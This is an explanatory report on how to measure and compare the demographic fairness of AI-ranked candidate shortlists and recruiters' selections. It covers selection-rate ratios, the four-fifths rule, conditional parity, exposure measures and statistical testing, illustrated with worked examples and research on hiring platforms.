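# Fairness of AI Top-K Candidate Shortlists Compared with Human Selection Decisions in Recruitment

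## How shortlists are made and what is being compared

Recruiting software can rank the candidates for a job from the closest apparent match to the weakest. The first names form a top-K shortlist, where K is the number of places on the list. Employers and recruitment agencies use such rankings because they have more candidates than anyone can review. *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (Fabris, Rus and colleagues, 2025) reports that a corporate job posting draws hundreds of candidates, often more than 200.

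A recruiter working without the ranking also produces a list of candidates. If both lists come from the same candidate pool, meaning the people who could have been selected, we can compare which has the better balance between, for example, men and women or ethnic groups. The comparison helps employers decide whether a person needs to check the software's list before anyone acts on it.

### One vacancy, two kinds of pool

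*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) divides hiring into four stages. Sourcing gathers candidates, screening cuts them to a manageable number, and selection covers interviews and the offer. Evaluation comes after the hire, in performance reviews and promotions, and its records are often used to train later hiring software. Ranking happens during sourcing or screening. The same CV-scoring program can be used in either stage, but it ranks a different group of people in each.

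*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes sourcing at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which also recruits for other companies. A recruiter picks a job from a queue. The software scores CVs from a database of more than 180,000 against the text of the job posting and offers the 100 best matches. These candidates have not applied for the job. The recruiter can go through the 100 matches, or skip them and search the database by keyword, place, job title and various filters. On average, a recruiter sees the summaries of about 106 CVs per job, opens 24 and contacts 23 people. About 15% of those contacted respond positively, 14% respond negatively and the rest never answer. The client company conducts the interviews and makes the hire, and Jobindex does not learn whom it hired.

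The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, describes the usual steps in screening applications in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications and turns them into a score or a rank. High scorers may go on to an interview with the hiring manager, while applicants below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter has looked at them. The ICO's *Key findings* describes one company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places. Some employers first ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether applicants have the right to work in the UK, and remove people based on their answers before scoring starts.

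In screening, the pool is everyone who applied, or everyone left after the yes-or-no questions. In sourcing, it is everyone who once uploaded a CV and keeps it visible, including many people with no interest in the job and no training for it. The company with 100 places takes one applicant in 100, while a Jobindex recruiter contacts roughly one person in 8,000. Selection rates from the two settings therefore aren't comparable. The harm also differs, because a rejected applicant knows the job existed and someone passed over in sourcing may not.

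### Who decides

Three arrangements recur in the research. In the human-alone arrangement, recruiters choose without seeing any recommendations. Jobindex recruiters who skip the recommendations still use an ordinary search engine, so the order of results can affect whom they consider. In interviews at the agency for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), one staff member described starting at the top and stopping at 30 qualified people, although the second page might hold as many again. A recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV.

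AI-alone means that the top of the ranking goes through with no review. At Jobindex this is a thought experiment: for each job, Kaya and Bogers take as many names from the top of the ranking as the recruiter really contacted, and suppose that the agency had written to those people instead. Elsewhere it seems to be ordinary practice. During 2025 the ICO approached 37 employers, and the ICO's *Introduction* to its findings reports that 16 of them were probably making decisions about candidates by software alone. Most of the 37 had thought their use fell outside that category. (The regulator picked employers that looked likely to use such tools, so 16 out of 37 is no guide to employers in general.)

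Human-with-AI covers recruiters who have seen the ranking before they choose, but their involvement varies widely. At one end, a recruiter reads the recommendations, keeps a few and then searches further. At the other is a case in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, where a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but in practice concentrates on the greens, may open some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. Within a single vacancy, the highest-rated applicants may therefore get human-with-AI selection and the lowest-rated AI-alone, so an employer who calls the whole process "human-reviewed" is right about only some of the applicants.

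### How common ranking tools are

Good figures on AI use in personnel work are scarce. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* reports a 2025 survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, in which 18% of establishments regularly used AI in personnel work and another 7% were running pilots. The 18% covers all personnel uses, not just ranking. It may also be too high, because 62% of establishments in the same survey regularly used at least one AI application, whereas Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with ten or more staff used any AI, as reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. IAB (2026), from a German labour-market research institute, found that just under 25% of German establishments used generative AI in 2025. The definitions and samples differ, so these comparisons are not conclusive, but the 18% figure seems more likely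 to overstate the use of AI for ranking than to understate it.

A German survey by the staffing company Randstad and the ifo Institute for economic research collected answers from 538 HR managers (Randstad, 2025). Among firms that already use AI in recruiting, 70% use it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyse CVs or questionnaires and 31% to preselect candidates. CV analysis is about twice as common in firms with 500 or more employees (47%) as in those with fewer than 50 (23%). These figures suggest that only a minority of German firms use software to sort applicants so far. The share of applicants sorted this way could be much larger, because big firms receive so many of the applications, but none of these surveys measures it.

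### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group's members in the pool who make the list. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, give an example with 80 white and 40 Black applicants, of whom the employer hires 48 and 12:

- white applicants: 48 / 80 = 60%
- Black applicants: 12 / 40 = 30%
- selection-rate ratio: 30% / 60% = 0.5

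A ratio of 1 means parity. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible adverse impact. The rule's legal weight is a separate question. With the number of white hires unchanged, this employer would have needed to hire 20 Black applicants rather than 12 for the ratio to be at least 0.8.

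The ratio depends on the make-up of both the list and the pool, though it is easy to confuse with the make-up of the list alone. The ratio is low here because Black applicants are a third of the pool but only a fifth of the hires. A shortlist that is 80% male has a ratio of 1 if the pool is also 80% male.

The ratio is also unstable when shortlists are short. If a ten-person shortlist from a pool of 50 men and 50 women has five of each, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 1. Replacing one woman with a man lowers it to 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. A single shortlist is very weak evidence about bias, so researchers pool many jobs before calculating the ratio.

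### What balance measures and what it leaves out

Demographic balance is the extent to which selection rates are independent of group membership. In its plainest form it covers the whole pool. Conditional demographic parity (CDP) asks for the same thing inside a defined set of candidates, Q, which might be the people qualified for the job:

P(selected | woman, Q) = P(selected | man, Q)

If Q is the entire database, this is the plain version again. Everything then hangs on who belongs in Q.

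A balanced shortlist is also different from a balanced ranking. Engineers have designed "fair ranking" methods that give each group a similar share of the places near the top, assuming that similar visibility will lead to similar selection. Fabris and colleagues tested that assumption and found that it does not always hold, because a person still chooses from the list.

Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 recruiters, other agency staff, jobseekers and company representatives, and first asked them what fairness in hiring meant. The answers were overwhelmingly about individuals, with participants saying that people with the qualifications should have the same chance whatever their age, gender or origin. When asked how one might check a list of 20 recommended candidates, participants shifted towards balance between groups. One reasoned that if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women,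 about one in five of those contacted should be a woman. The interviews show that the same person can readily hold both ideas, but they are weak evidence of what the public believes, because the sample was small and drawn from people connected to one Danish agency (seven of the nine jobseekers were men).

An employer can satisfy either idea without satisfying the other. It could reach a ratio of 1 by choosing the best-qualified men and picking women at random, which would be unfair to the most capable women. It could also treat equally qualified people alike and still have a low ratio, because fewer women in the pool hold the required qualification. Conditioning on qualifications deals with this second case. But as Kaya and Bogers point out, women's training and work experience may differ from men's because of past exclusion, and a measure that takes qualifications as given will count the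 result as fair.

Accuracy is a separate question of whether the people on the shortlist can do the job. Checking it requires data on outcomes, which exist only for candidates whom someone chose to interview or hire. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Jobindex has even less data. Its closest measure is the candidate's reply, which is a better sign of interest in the job than of skill at it.

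Perceived fairness is how fair candidates think the process is. Drawing on organisational psychology, Mujtaba and Mahapatra divide it into distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (how the decision was made) and interactional justice (whether the organisation treated people with respect and explained itself). Three of the Danish jobseekers defined fairness partly as getting feedback from the company, and one of them wanted a "decent reject" that gave the reasons. Selection-rate ratios do not measure this. Studies disagree on whether people see AI or human decisions as fairer. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Choung, Seberger and David in which online participants saw AI hiring decisions as fairer than human ones, and work by Cai, Zhang and Zhang in which applicants saw AI screening of CVs as less fair.

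### Two expectations

People who hope algorithms will make hiring fairer point to recruiters' poor record. Bertrand and Mullainathan showed in 2004 that identical CVs drew 50% more callbacks under white-sounding names than under African-American ones. On an online recruitment platform, Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler found that people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4–19% fewer contact messages than others. Supporters argue that software applies the same criteria to every CV and does not tire. It can run without names or photographs, and its owner can test and correct it, which is hard to do with a recruiter's intuition. The ICO accepts much of this argument, writing in its introduction that safe and responsible deployment "can, in fact, overcome many bias and discrimination issues".

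Others fear that AI will make shortlists less fair, because ranking models learn from the past decisions of recruiters, whose own record is poor. Mujtaba and Mahapatra list several ways bias can enter a model. The human ratings in the training data may be biased, and so may the outcome the model is trained to predict. For example, a model that predicts how long someone will stay in a job can score women lower if women at that firm have tended to leave sooner. Removing gender from the data does not solve the problem, since other details can stand in for it. Amazon abandoned a candidate-scoring tool that gave women's CVs lower scores, and the tool could infer gender from the name of an all-female college. Critics also worry about scale, because a biased model repeats the same error in every vacancy it is used for, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only their own vacancies.

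The ICO commissioned focus groups with 33 jobseekers, which Revealing Reality describes in *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025). According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, participants accepted that automation could remove bias from hiring but also worried that it would introduce new bias.

The two camps do not contradict each other, because they mostly cite evidence about different things. Callback experiments show that recruiters discriminate, but they do not test how a ranking would have treated the same applicants. Amazon's tool was biased against women, but its scores alone do not show whether Amazon's recruiters were less biased against them. At the start of 2025, Fabris and colleagues still considered it an open question whether algorithmic hiring is less biased than the methods it replaces, and which kinds are.

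## Measuring both lists on the same terms

To find out whether recruiters or software would produce the better-balanced shortlist for the same vacancy, a researcher has to draw both lists from the same people, give them the same number of places and put them through the same arithmetic. That takes five steps:

1. Fix the pool. List everyone whom both the recruiter and the software could have selected at the time, and count the members of each group.
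2. Match K. If the recruiter selected 20 people for a job, take the first 20 names in the ranking for that job.
3. Match the stage. Compare those names with the decision they would replace.
4. Compute the selection-rate ratio of each list, job by job.
5. Test the paired difference. Subtract one ratio from the other within each job, and check whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

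Matching K matters because a ranking can be balanced at one depth and unbalanced at another. If the top 100 names include 40 women and the top 20 include only 6, a researcher who compares the recruiter's 20 choices with all 100 names will miss the lower share of women near the top. At Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers matched K, recruiters have instructions to contact 15 to 25 people depending on the position. The method relies on the recruiter's judgement about when to stop. An employer whose software rejects everyone below a threshold score might get five names for one job and sixty for the next, and a matched-K comparison provides little information about the balance of those lists.

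The list of people a recruiter contacted is the closest match to the software's shortlist. There are also records of the CV summaries the recruiter saw and the CVs they opened, but neither is a selection. The summaries are mostly whatever the search engine returned, so they reflect the search engine more than the recruiter. The list of people hired is also a poor match, because by then some candidates have declined and the employer has interviewed the rest, while nobody has put the software's list through those stages.

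### Who belongs in the pool

Conditional demographic parity (CDP) requires equal selection rates across demographic groups among candidates who share the same value of a characteristic R. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) defines R as a characteristic that may legitimately affect selection, such as occupation or level of qualification. Parity must hold for every value of R, and the selection-rate ratio for each value is called the CDP ratio.

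Participants in Kaya and Bogers's interviews wanted qualifications to count and the shortlist to reflect the qualified people available. One jobseeker gave the example of nursing, where a list that was half male would over-represent men. Only one of the 40 participants fully supported equal quotas. CDP fits these views because it takes qualifications into account and sets no fixed 50:50 target. However, Kaya and Bogers made this connection themselves, and no participant named the measure. The interviewers had also given participants a group-based definition of fairness, which may have influenced their answers.

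The choice of R can change the answer. Suppose a database holds 1,000 engineers, 800 of them men, and 1,000 nurses, 800 of them women. Recruiters contact 60 engineers and 20 nurses, and within each occupation they contact men and women in proportion to their numbers.

| | Men in pool | Women in pool | Men contacted | Women contacted | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 800 | 200 | 48 | 12 | 1.00 |
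| Nurses | 200 | 800 | 4 | 16 | 1.00 |
| Together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 52 | 28 | 0.54 |

The ratio is 0.54 because employers wanted three times as many engineers as nurses. As a result, women in the database hear about fewer jobs than men do. But nobody here favoured a man over a woman in the same occupation, so the ratio isn't evidence that the recruiters treat women engineers or women nurses worse.

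Pooling can also hide bias. If recruiters contacted 40 engineers, 36 of them men, and 40 nurses, 36 of them women, the pooled ratio would be 1. Yet a female engineer's chance of contact would be only 0.44 times a male engineer's, and male nurses would be at the same disadvantage compared with female nurses.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) revisits the best-known real example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, a ratio of just under 0.8. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments whose figures the paper reproduces. Women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. With each department weighted by its number of applicants, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected,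 a slight advantage for women.

Pooling distorts a comparison between a recruiter and a ranking less than these examples suggest, provided both lists cover the same vacancies. If parity within occupations would put 28 women among 80 contacts, that number is the same for either selector, and the list with more women still has the higher pooled ratio. But pooling makes it unreliable to judge either list against a fixed threshold such as 1 or 0.8. The comparison between selectors also becomes unreliable if they handle different vacancies, for instance if recruiters use the software for engineers and work alone on nurses. One solution is to calculate how many women would be selected for each job in proportion to their share of its pool, add these numbers up, and compare the total with the number of women actually selected. In the table above, the expected total is 12 + 16 = 28, which is exactly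 the number of women contacted.

Narrowing the pool to qualified candidates carries its own risks. Qualifications may reflect past exclusion, and Castelnovo and colleagues warn that the score measuring them may be biased too. In the extreme case, a researcher who conditions on every detail of a CV compares each woman only with men whose CVs are identical to hers. Any program that ignores gender then passes the fairness test, even if it penalises career breaks. People also disagree about what counts as a qualification. Kaya and Bogers interviewed sales staff, one of whom wanted to include personality and another cultural fit.

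Sometimes researchers cannot see the pool. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, had lists of results from a résumé search engine but not the true make-up of the candidates behind each search, so they used each list's average make-up as its baseline. This shows whether women are ranked lower than men within a list, but not whether the search engine left women out, as the researchers acknowledge. Screening has the same problem if the pool is counted only after the yes-or-no questions, because neither ratio then includes any imbalance those questions cause.

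### What a single shortlist can show

In a hypothetical pool of 600 men and 400 women, a recruiter selects 20 people, 7 of them women, while the top 20 of the AI ranking include 6 women.

- recruiter: (7 / 400) / (13 / 600) = 0.81
- ranking: (6 / 400) / (14 / 600) = 0.64

The two lists differ by one woman, yet one passes the four-fifths rule and the other fails by a wide margin. Parity would mean 8 women. A lottery that gave every candidate the same chance would choose 6 or fewer women in about a quarter of such jobs, so the ranking's result is not unusual.

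With very short lists, parity may be impossible. A three-person shortlist from this pool has a ratio of 0.75 if it includes one woman and 3 if it includes two, and no three-person shortlist can have a ratio between these. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a system for LinkedIn's recruiter search that allows for this. It aims for the target number of candidates from a group, rounded up or down, so either one woman or two would be acceptable here.

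US guidance makes similar allowances. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's may not amount to adverse impact if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Official guidance quoted in DCI Consulting's *Minuscule Shortfalls* generally advises against enforcement where one different selection would turn adverse impact against a group into a higher selection rate for that group. The three-person shortlist fits this description. (The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on disparate impact in hiring to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The arithmetic would be the same without them.)

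DCI Consulting (2010) names the Z-test and Fisher's exact test as the two most common ways to check for statistical significance. Fisher's test calculates the lottery probability directly. The Z-test divides the difference between two selection rates by its standard error, the size of difference that chance typically produces. OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, normally uses the Z-test for pools of 30 or more and counts a value of at least 2 in either direction as significant, according to its guidance page *employee selection procedures*. For the ranking above, the value is about 0.9. The top 20 could include as few as 4 women, a ratio of 0.38, without the value reaching 2. With just 20 places, the test can detect only a severe imbalance, even in a pool of 1,000.

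Combining even ten jobs makes it much easier to tell a real gap from chance. If the ranking put 6 women on each of ten such lists, the total would be 60, nearly three standard deviations below the 80 expected under parity. The recruiter's total of 70 would be about one and a half standard deviations below, which is still compatible with chance.

The two lists for a job share a pool and often some names, so they should be compared by the difference between them within each job. Separate tests against parity don't make this comparison, so they can't establish that the ranking is worse, even if its shortfall is significant and the recruiter's is not. Kaya and Bogers use a permutation test on the paired differences. If neither selector tends to choose more women than the other, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random and recalculates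 the average difference, 100,000 times in their case. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one. Suppose the recruiter's list is better balanced in five jobs out of five, by the same margin each time. Two of the 32 possible patterns of signs are as one-sided as this, so the p-value is about 6%. With six jobs out of six, it would be about 3%.

Ratios are awkward to average across jobs. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 show equal and opposite advantages, but their average is 1.25, which looks like an advantage for women. A list with no men has no ratio. Taking logarithms fixes the averaging but not the missing ratios. When a paired comparison of men and women uses the same pool and the same K for both lists, the list with more women always has the higher ratio, so it is easier to test the difference in the number of women. Kaya and Bogers instead merge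 each month's jobs before calculating their main ratios. This gives steadier figures but brings back the problem of the engineers and nurses.

In very large datasets, by contrast, even a negligible disparity can be statistically significant. With a million selections from an evenly split pool, a ratio of 0.99 would be about five standard errors from parity. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommend reporting the size of a disparity, not just its significance. They also warn against searching every subdivision for bias. A researcher who tests 87 job categories at the 5% level should expect about four false alarms from a fair selector. It is safer to choose the categories before looking at the results, or to combine them into one weighted figure.

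### When the order of the names matters

If an employer writes to everyone in the top 20, the twentieth person gets the same message as the first. A plain count that ignores order is then enough, so it suits the comparison between an AI-alone shortlist and a recruiter's final choices. Order matters when someone reads down the list and may stop early, or when the employer invites people one at a time until the interview slots are full.

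The simplest rank-sensitive measure is skew at K. Geyik and colleagues define it, for one group and the first k names, as

skew = ln(group's share of the first k names / group's desired share)

The desired share may come from the pool, a legal requirement or a voluntary target. A skew of zero means the group has exactly that share, and a negative skew means it has less. In the paper's example, the qualified candidates are 32,000 men and 48,000 women, and the first 100 names include 20 men. Men have 20% of the places but make up 40% of the pool, so their skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4), or −0.69. The paper gives this as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm. Women's skew is ln(0.8 / 0.6), or 0.29.

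At a single value of k, skew adds nothing to a count. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) points out that zero skew, measured against the pool's proportions, is equivalent to statistical parity. The difference between two groups' skews is the logarithm of the ratio of their selection rates. Skew becomes useful when a researcher calculates it at several depths, say 5, 10 and 20, to see whether women are bunched near the bottom of the list.

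Geyik and colleagues also use NDKL, which combines all depths into one number. It measures how far the mix of groups is from the target at each depth, then averages the results, giving more weight to the top. One drawback is that, with a 50:50 target, a list that under-represents women gets the same score as one that under-represents men to the same extent. Fabris and colleagues add, in their survey of algorithmic hiring, that an advantage at one depth does not cancel a disadvantage at another and can make the score worse. A real list also cannot reach the ideal score of zero, because the first name alone always belongs to a single group.

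Exposure measures give each position a weight for the attention it probably receives, and add up the weights for each group. In their shortlisting experiment, Fabris and colleagues use one formula for visibility and another for the result:

exposure difference = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₁ + E₂)

shortlisting disparity = (p₁ − p₂) / max(p₁, p₂)

E₁ and E₂ are the total attention weights of European and non-European candidates, and p₁ and p₂ are their selection rates. When European candidates have the higher rate, the disparity is 1 minus the selection-rate ratio. Only the second formula uses the choices people made.

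Exposure also depends heavily on how the researcher assumes readers divide their attention, so the same list can appear to favour women, men or neither. Suppose a list has six names in the order woman, man, man, man, woman, woman. If each position gets half the attention of the one above, women receive 56% of the total. If attention falls by only a tenth at each step, they receive 48%. If the recruiter reads every name equally carefully, the split is 50:50.

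Sapiezynski and colleagues tested whether any attention curve from a standard family would balance exposure between men and women in each of 412 résumé-search lists, all with at least 100 names. About 92% of the lists could be balanced to within one standard error, and all of them to within two. The test is lenient because the curve that balances a list may not resemble how recruiters read. When the researchers limited the curves to readers who see between 10% and 50% of the names, women were under-represented more often than men at every setting they tried.

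### Near-ties at the cut-off

A ranking gives an exact order even when the candidates are almost impossible to tell apart. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, examined how much this matters on a widely used hiring platform. They took pools of 1,000 candidates and assumed that recruiters would see the top 50. They repeatedly hid random parts of each candidate's profile and rescored it, which gave a range of possible scores. They then drew a score for each candidate from these ranges, ranked the candidates, and repeated this many times. This gave each candidate a rank set, which is the probability of landing at each rank.

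Most candidates' rank sets overlapped so much that Nair and colleagues called them indistinguishable. For 16 job advertisements, they compared the ordinary top 50 with a top 50 based on each candidate's average rank. The two lists shared 41 names for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, none for a business development job, and about 13 in the middle of the range. For two data engineer advertisements, the lists shared 15 names and 4 names.

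These figures may exaggerate the instability. Hiding part of a CV removes information, and a candidate whose score drops when the software cannot see their degree is not necessarily tied with anyone. Because nobody knows the correct order, the results measure how sensitive the ranking is but not how often it is wrong. Nair and colleagues did not measure the balance between groups, but an example shows how ties could affect a selection-rate ratio. Suppose that in the pool of 600 men and 400 women, 14 people, 4 of them women, are clearly at the top, and six women and six men are practically tied for the last six places. Depending on how the software breaks the ties, the shortlist could include 4 to 10 women, giving a ratio between 0.38 and 1.5.

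A researcher can deal with this by calculating the ratio at several cut-offs near K, or by averaging over many random tie-breaks. With rank sets, each person is weighted by their probability of making the list, so someone with a 60% chance counts as 0.6 of a place. In the example, the six tied women would count as three places in total, which brings the shortlist to 7 women and the ratio to 0.81. Recruiters' choices are similarly uncertain, since another recruiter might have chosen differently on the same day, but the records usually contain only one choice per job.

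### Missing and inferred demographics

All these calculations assume that the researcher knows each person's group. Employers often haven't asked for this information, sometimes deliberately. Jobindex stopped asking new jobseekers for their age and gender in September 2021 so that recruiters could not take them into account. That may protect candidates from a prejudiced recruiter, but it makes prejudice harder to detect. In the United States, the Trump administration wants to end a 60-year-old requirement for tens of thousands of private employers to report workforce demographics each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to identify the pool for a shortlist, but they are one of the few outside sources on the demographics of firms' workforces.

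Researchers commonly fill the gap by inferring gender from first names. Kaya and Bogers built a table from about 600,000 names with self-reported genders, and in tests it had an F₁ score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of about 99 out of 100. It gave no label for 5.5% of people, which amounts to about one person on a 20-name shortlist. In the earlier example, the recruiter and the ranking differed by only one person. Photographs seem to be less reliable than names. When Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pictures from a dating site through the Face++ software, its gender label differed from the person's own for 13% of profiles it classed as white, 11% of those it classed as Asian and 8% of those it classed as Black.

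Random errors make disparities look smaller than they are. If the software mislabels one in ten men and one in ten women, the ranking's true ratio of 0.64 appears as about 0.71 on average, and the recruiter's 0.81 as about 0.85. The gap between the two ratios also shrinks, so a difference that remains visible despite this kind of error is probably real. Uneven errors are more serious. Kaya and Bogers note that name tables tend to work less well for people from other cultural backgrounds. If one selector also chooses fewer of those people, the comparison between the lists can shift in either direction.

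One option is to leave out uncertain cases, but this changes the pool. In the résumé data that Sapiezynski and colleagues reused, the original researchers had dropped the 8% of candidates whose names were ambiguous. Sapiezynski and colleagues kept them and used the probabilities directly, so a person whose name is 60% likely to be a woman's counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. Another check is to repeat the analysis with only self-reported data. At Jobindex, this limits the analysis to people who registered before September 2021, who may differ from more recent jobseekers in age and experience.

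### Overlapping groups

A list can be balanced by gender and by age and still disadvantage a group defined by both. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. An employer selects 40 people: 15 younger men, 5 older men, 5 younger women and 15 older women. Men and women have equal selection rates, as do younger and older people, but a younger woman is only a third as likely to be selected as a younger man. Such a pattern is plausible, since staff at Jobindex told Kaya and Bogers that some client companies preferred not to have women with small children or women of an age to take maternity leave.

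Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, note that EU law has addressed intersectional discrimination, which is based on a combination of attributes, less often than direct or indirect discrimination. Measuring it is simple in principle. Geyik and colleagues treat every combination, such as each pairing of gender and age group, as a separate group with its own target share.

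Dividing candidates by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups makes 30 combinations, so at least 10 must have nobody on a 20-person shortlist. The four-fifths rule also becomes unreliable, because it compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Among 30 small groups, the highest rate will usually be partly due to chance, and even a fair lottery would appear to disadvantage many of the others. Researchers therefore need data from far more jobs than they would to compare only men and women, and they do better to compare each combination's rate with the rate for the whole pool. Errors in inferred data also build up, because a candidate is counted in the right combination only if all three labels are correct.

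## What theory predicts about rankings and human choices

A small difference between two groups' average scores can produce a large difference in their chances of making a shortlist. Suppose software scores a large pool of candidates. Men's and women's scores both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, but the women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. The distributions overlap so much that a woman picked at random outscores a man picked at random about 42% of the time.

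Let c be the cut-off, in standard deviations above the men's average, and Φ(x) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The selection-rate ratio of women to men is then

ratio = (1 − Φ(c + 0.3)) / (1 − Φ(c))

A cut-off at the men's average admits 50% of men and 38% of women, a ratio of 0.76. A cut-off that admits 10% of men admits 5.7% of women, a ratio of 0.57, and at one that admits 1% of men the ratio is 0.43. The ratio falls because there are fewer women per man at higher scores. In a pool with equal numbers of both, there are 96 women for every 100 men at the men's average score, 65 at the 10% cut-off and 48 at the 1% cut-off. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off*, a chapter by Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, tabulates such ratios for a range of gaps and cut-offs.

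So the same scores can pass the four-fifths rule when an employer selects many applicants and fail it when the employer selects few. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports selection rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants in data from the hiring-assessment company pymetrics. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, above the rule's 0.80 threshold. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the same gap in average scores would give a ratio of about 0.77 at a cut-off that selects 10% of white applicants.

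If K differs between the two lists, the shorter list will tend to have the lower ratio, even if the recruiter and the software use identical scores.

### When one group's scores are more spread out

The equal-spread model implies that the top of a ranking is its least balanced part. At Jobindex, however, Kaya and Bogers found that the top K was better balanced than the full list of 100, with a ratio of 0.70 compared with 0.64. A difference in spread is one possible cause. The table keeps the women's average score 0.3 below the men's and changes only how widely the women's scores vary.

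| Share of men admitted | Ratio, equal spread | Ratio, women's scores 20% more spread out | Ratio, women's scores 20% less spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.05 |

When the cut-off is near the middle of the score distribution, the spread of scores hardly matters. At a 1% cut-off, the spread matters more than the average, and women can be over-represented despite their lower average. An employer therefore can't predict the gender balance of a shortlist from the gap in average scores, and has to count the men and women on it.

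One group's scores can be more spread out because its members vary more in quality, or because the scores measure them less precisely. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses the second case. In its model, both groups have the same distribution of true quality and the scores are right on average for each, but the random error is larger for one group, perhaps because a recruiter has less experience of judging it or an algorithm has less data about it. If the employer takes the highest scorers and selects fewer than half the candidates, the group with larger errors is over-represented, because more of its members get very high scores by luck. That group is under-represented if the employer selects more than half, because more of its members also get very low scores by chance.

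By contrast, a careful chooser who knows about the errors pulls each unreliable score back towards the average before comparing candidates, so members of the imprecisely measured group seldom reach the top. Suppose men and women are equally able, but the software measures men exactly and women with an error as variable as quality itself. At a cut-off that admits 10% of men, using the raw scores admits 18% of women, or 1.8 times the rate for men. Discounting the same women's scores for their unreliability admits only 3.5% of them, or 0.35 times the rate for men.

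Discounting gives the best expected quality, but it requires the employer to know how large the errors are and to treat candidates differently by group. Emelianov and colleagues regard it as an ideal that nobody can carry out in practice. They prove that, in their model, imposing equal selection rates picks better people on average than taking the highest raw scores. This is a counterexample to the belief that balancing selection rates must lower quality, though it assumes that the groups are equally able and differ only in how precisely the scores measure them.

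In a model where an interview after the shortlist reveals true quality, equal selection rates on the shortlist still raise the quality of hires if the employer interviews only slightly more people than it hires, or if it interviews a very large share of the pool. Between those extremes, equal rates may lower quality, though by much less than they raise it in the other cases. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) finds that an equal-selection shortlist adds less diversity among the people hired the more closely the algorithm's criteria match the hiring manager's.

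### How noise can pass for fairness

Recruiters' choices contain noise, or variation unrelated to a candidate's merit or group. Suppose a recruiter has the same information as the software in the first example but makes a random error in judging each candidate, and these errors have the same variance as the scores. The total variance doubles, so the gap between men and women, measured in standard deviations, shrinks from 0.3 to 0.3/√2, or 0.21. If the cut-off moves so that 10% of men are still selected, 6.8% of women are selected, and the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rises from 0.57 to 0.68. Noise with five times the variance of the scores raises the ratio to 0.80, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and a lottery would give an expected ratio of 1.

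These results do not require the recruiter to judge women any better. If the scores measure ability correctly, the men selected without noise are on average 1.75 standard deviations above the average man. The men selected by the noisy recruiter are on average 1.24 above, and those selected by lottery are no better than average.

Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove a general result about this loss. If the share of people selected stays constant, scaling up any error in assessment never increases the proportion of those selected who meet a given standard, wherever that standard is set. A matched-K comparison also holds the number of places constant.

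The result is different if the employer fixes a pass mark and lets the number of passes vary. More noise can then raise the average quality of those who pass, even though mistakes do more harm overall. If errors are independent and normally distributed, this happens only when more than about 80% of candidates would pass without noise. This could apply to a lenient first screen, but not to a shortlist of 20 from a pool of hundreds.

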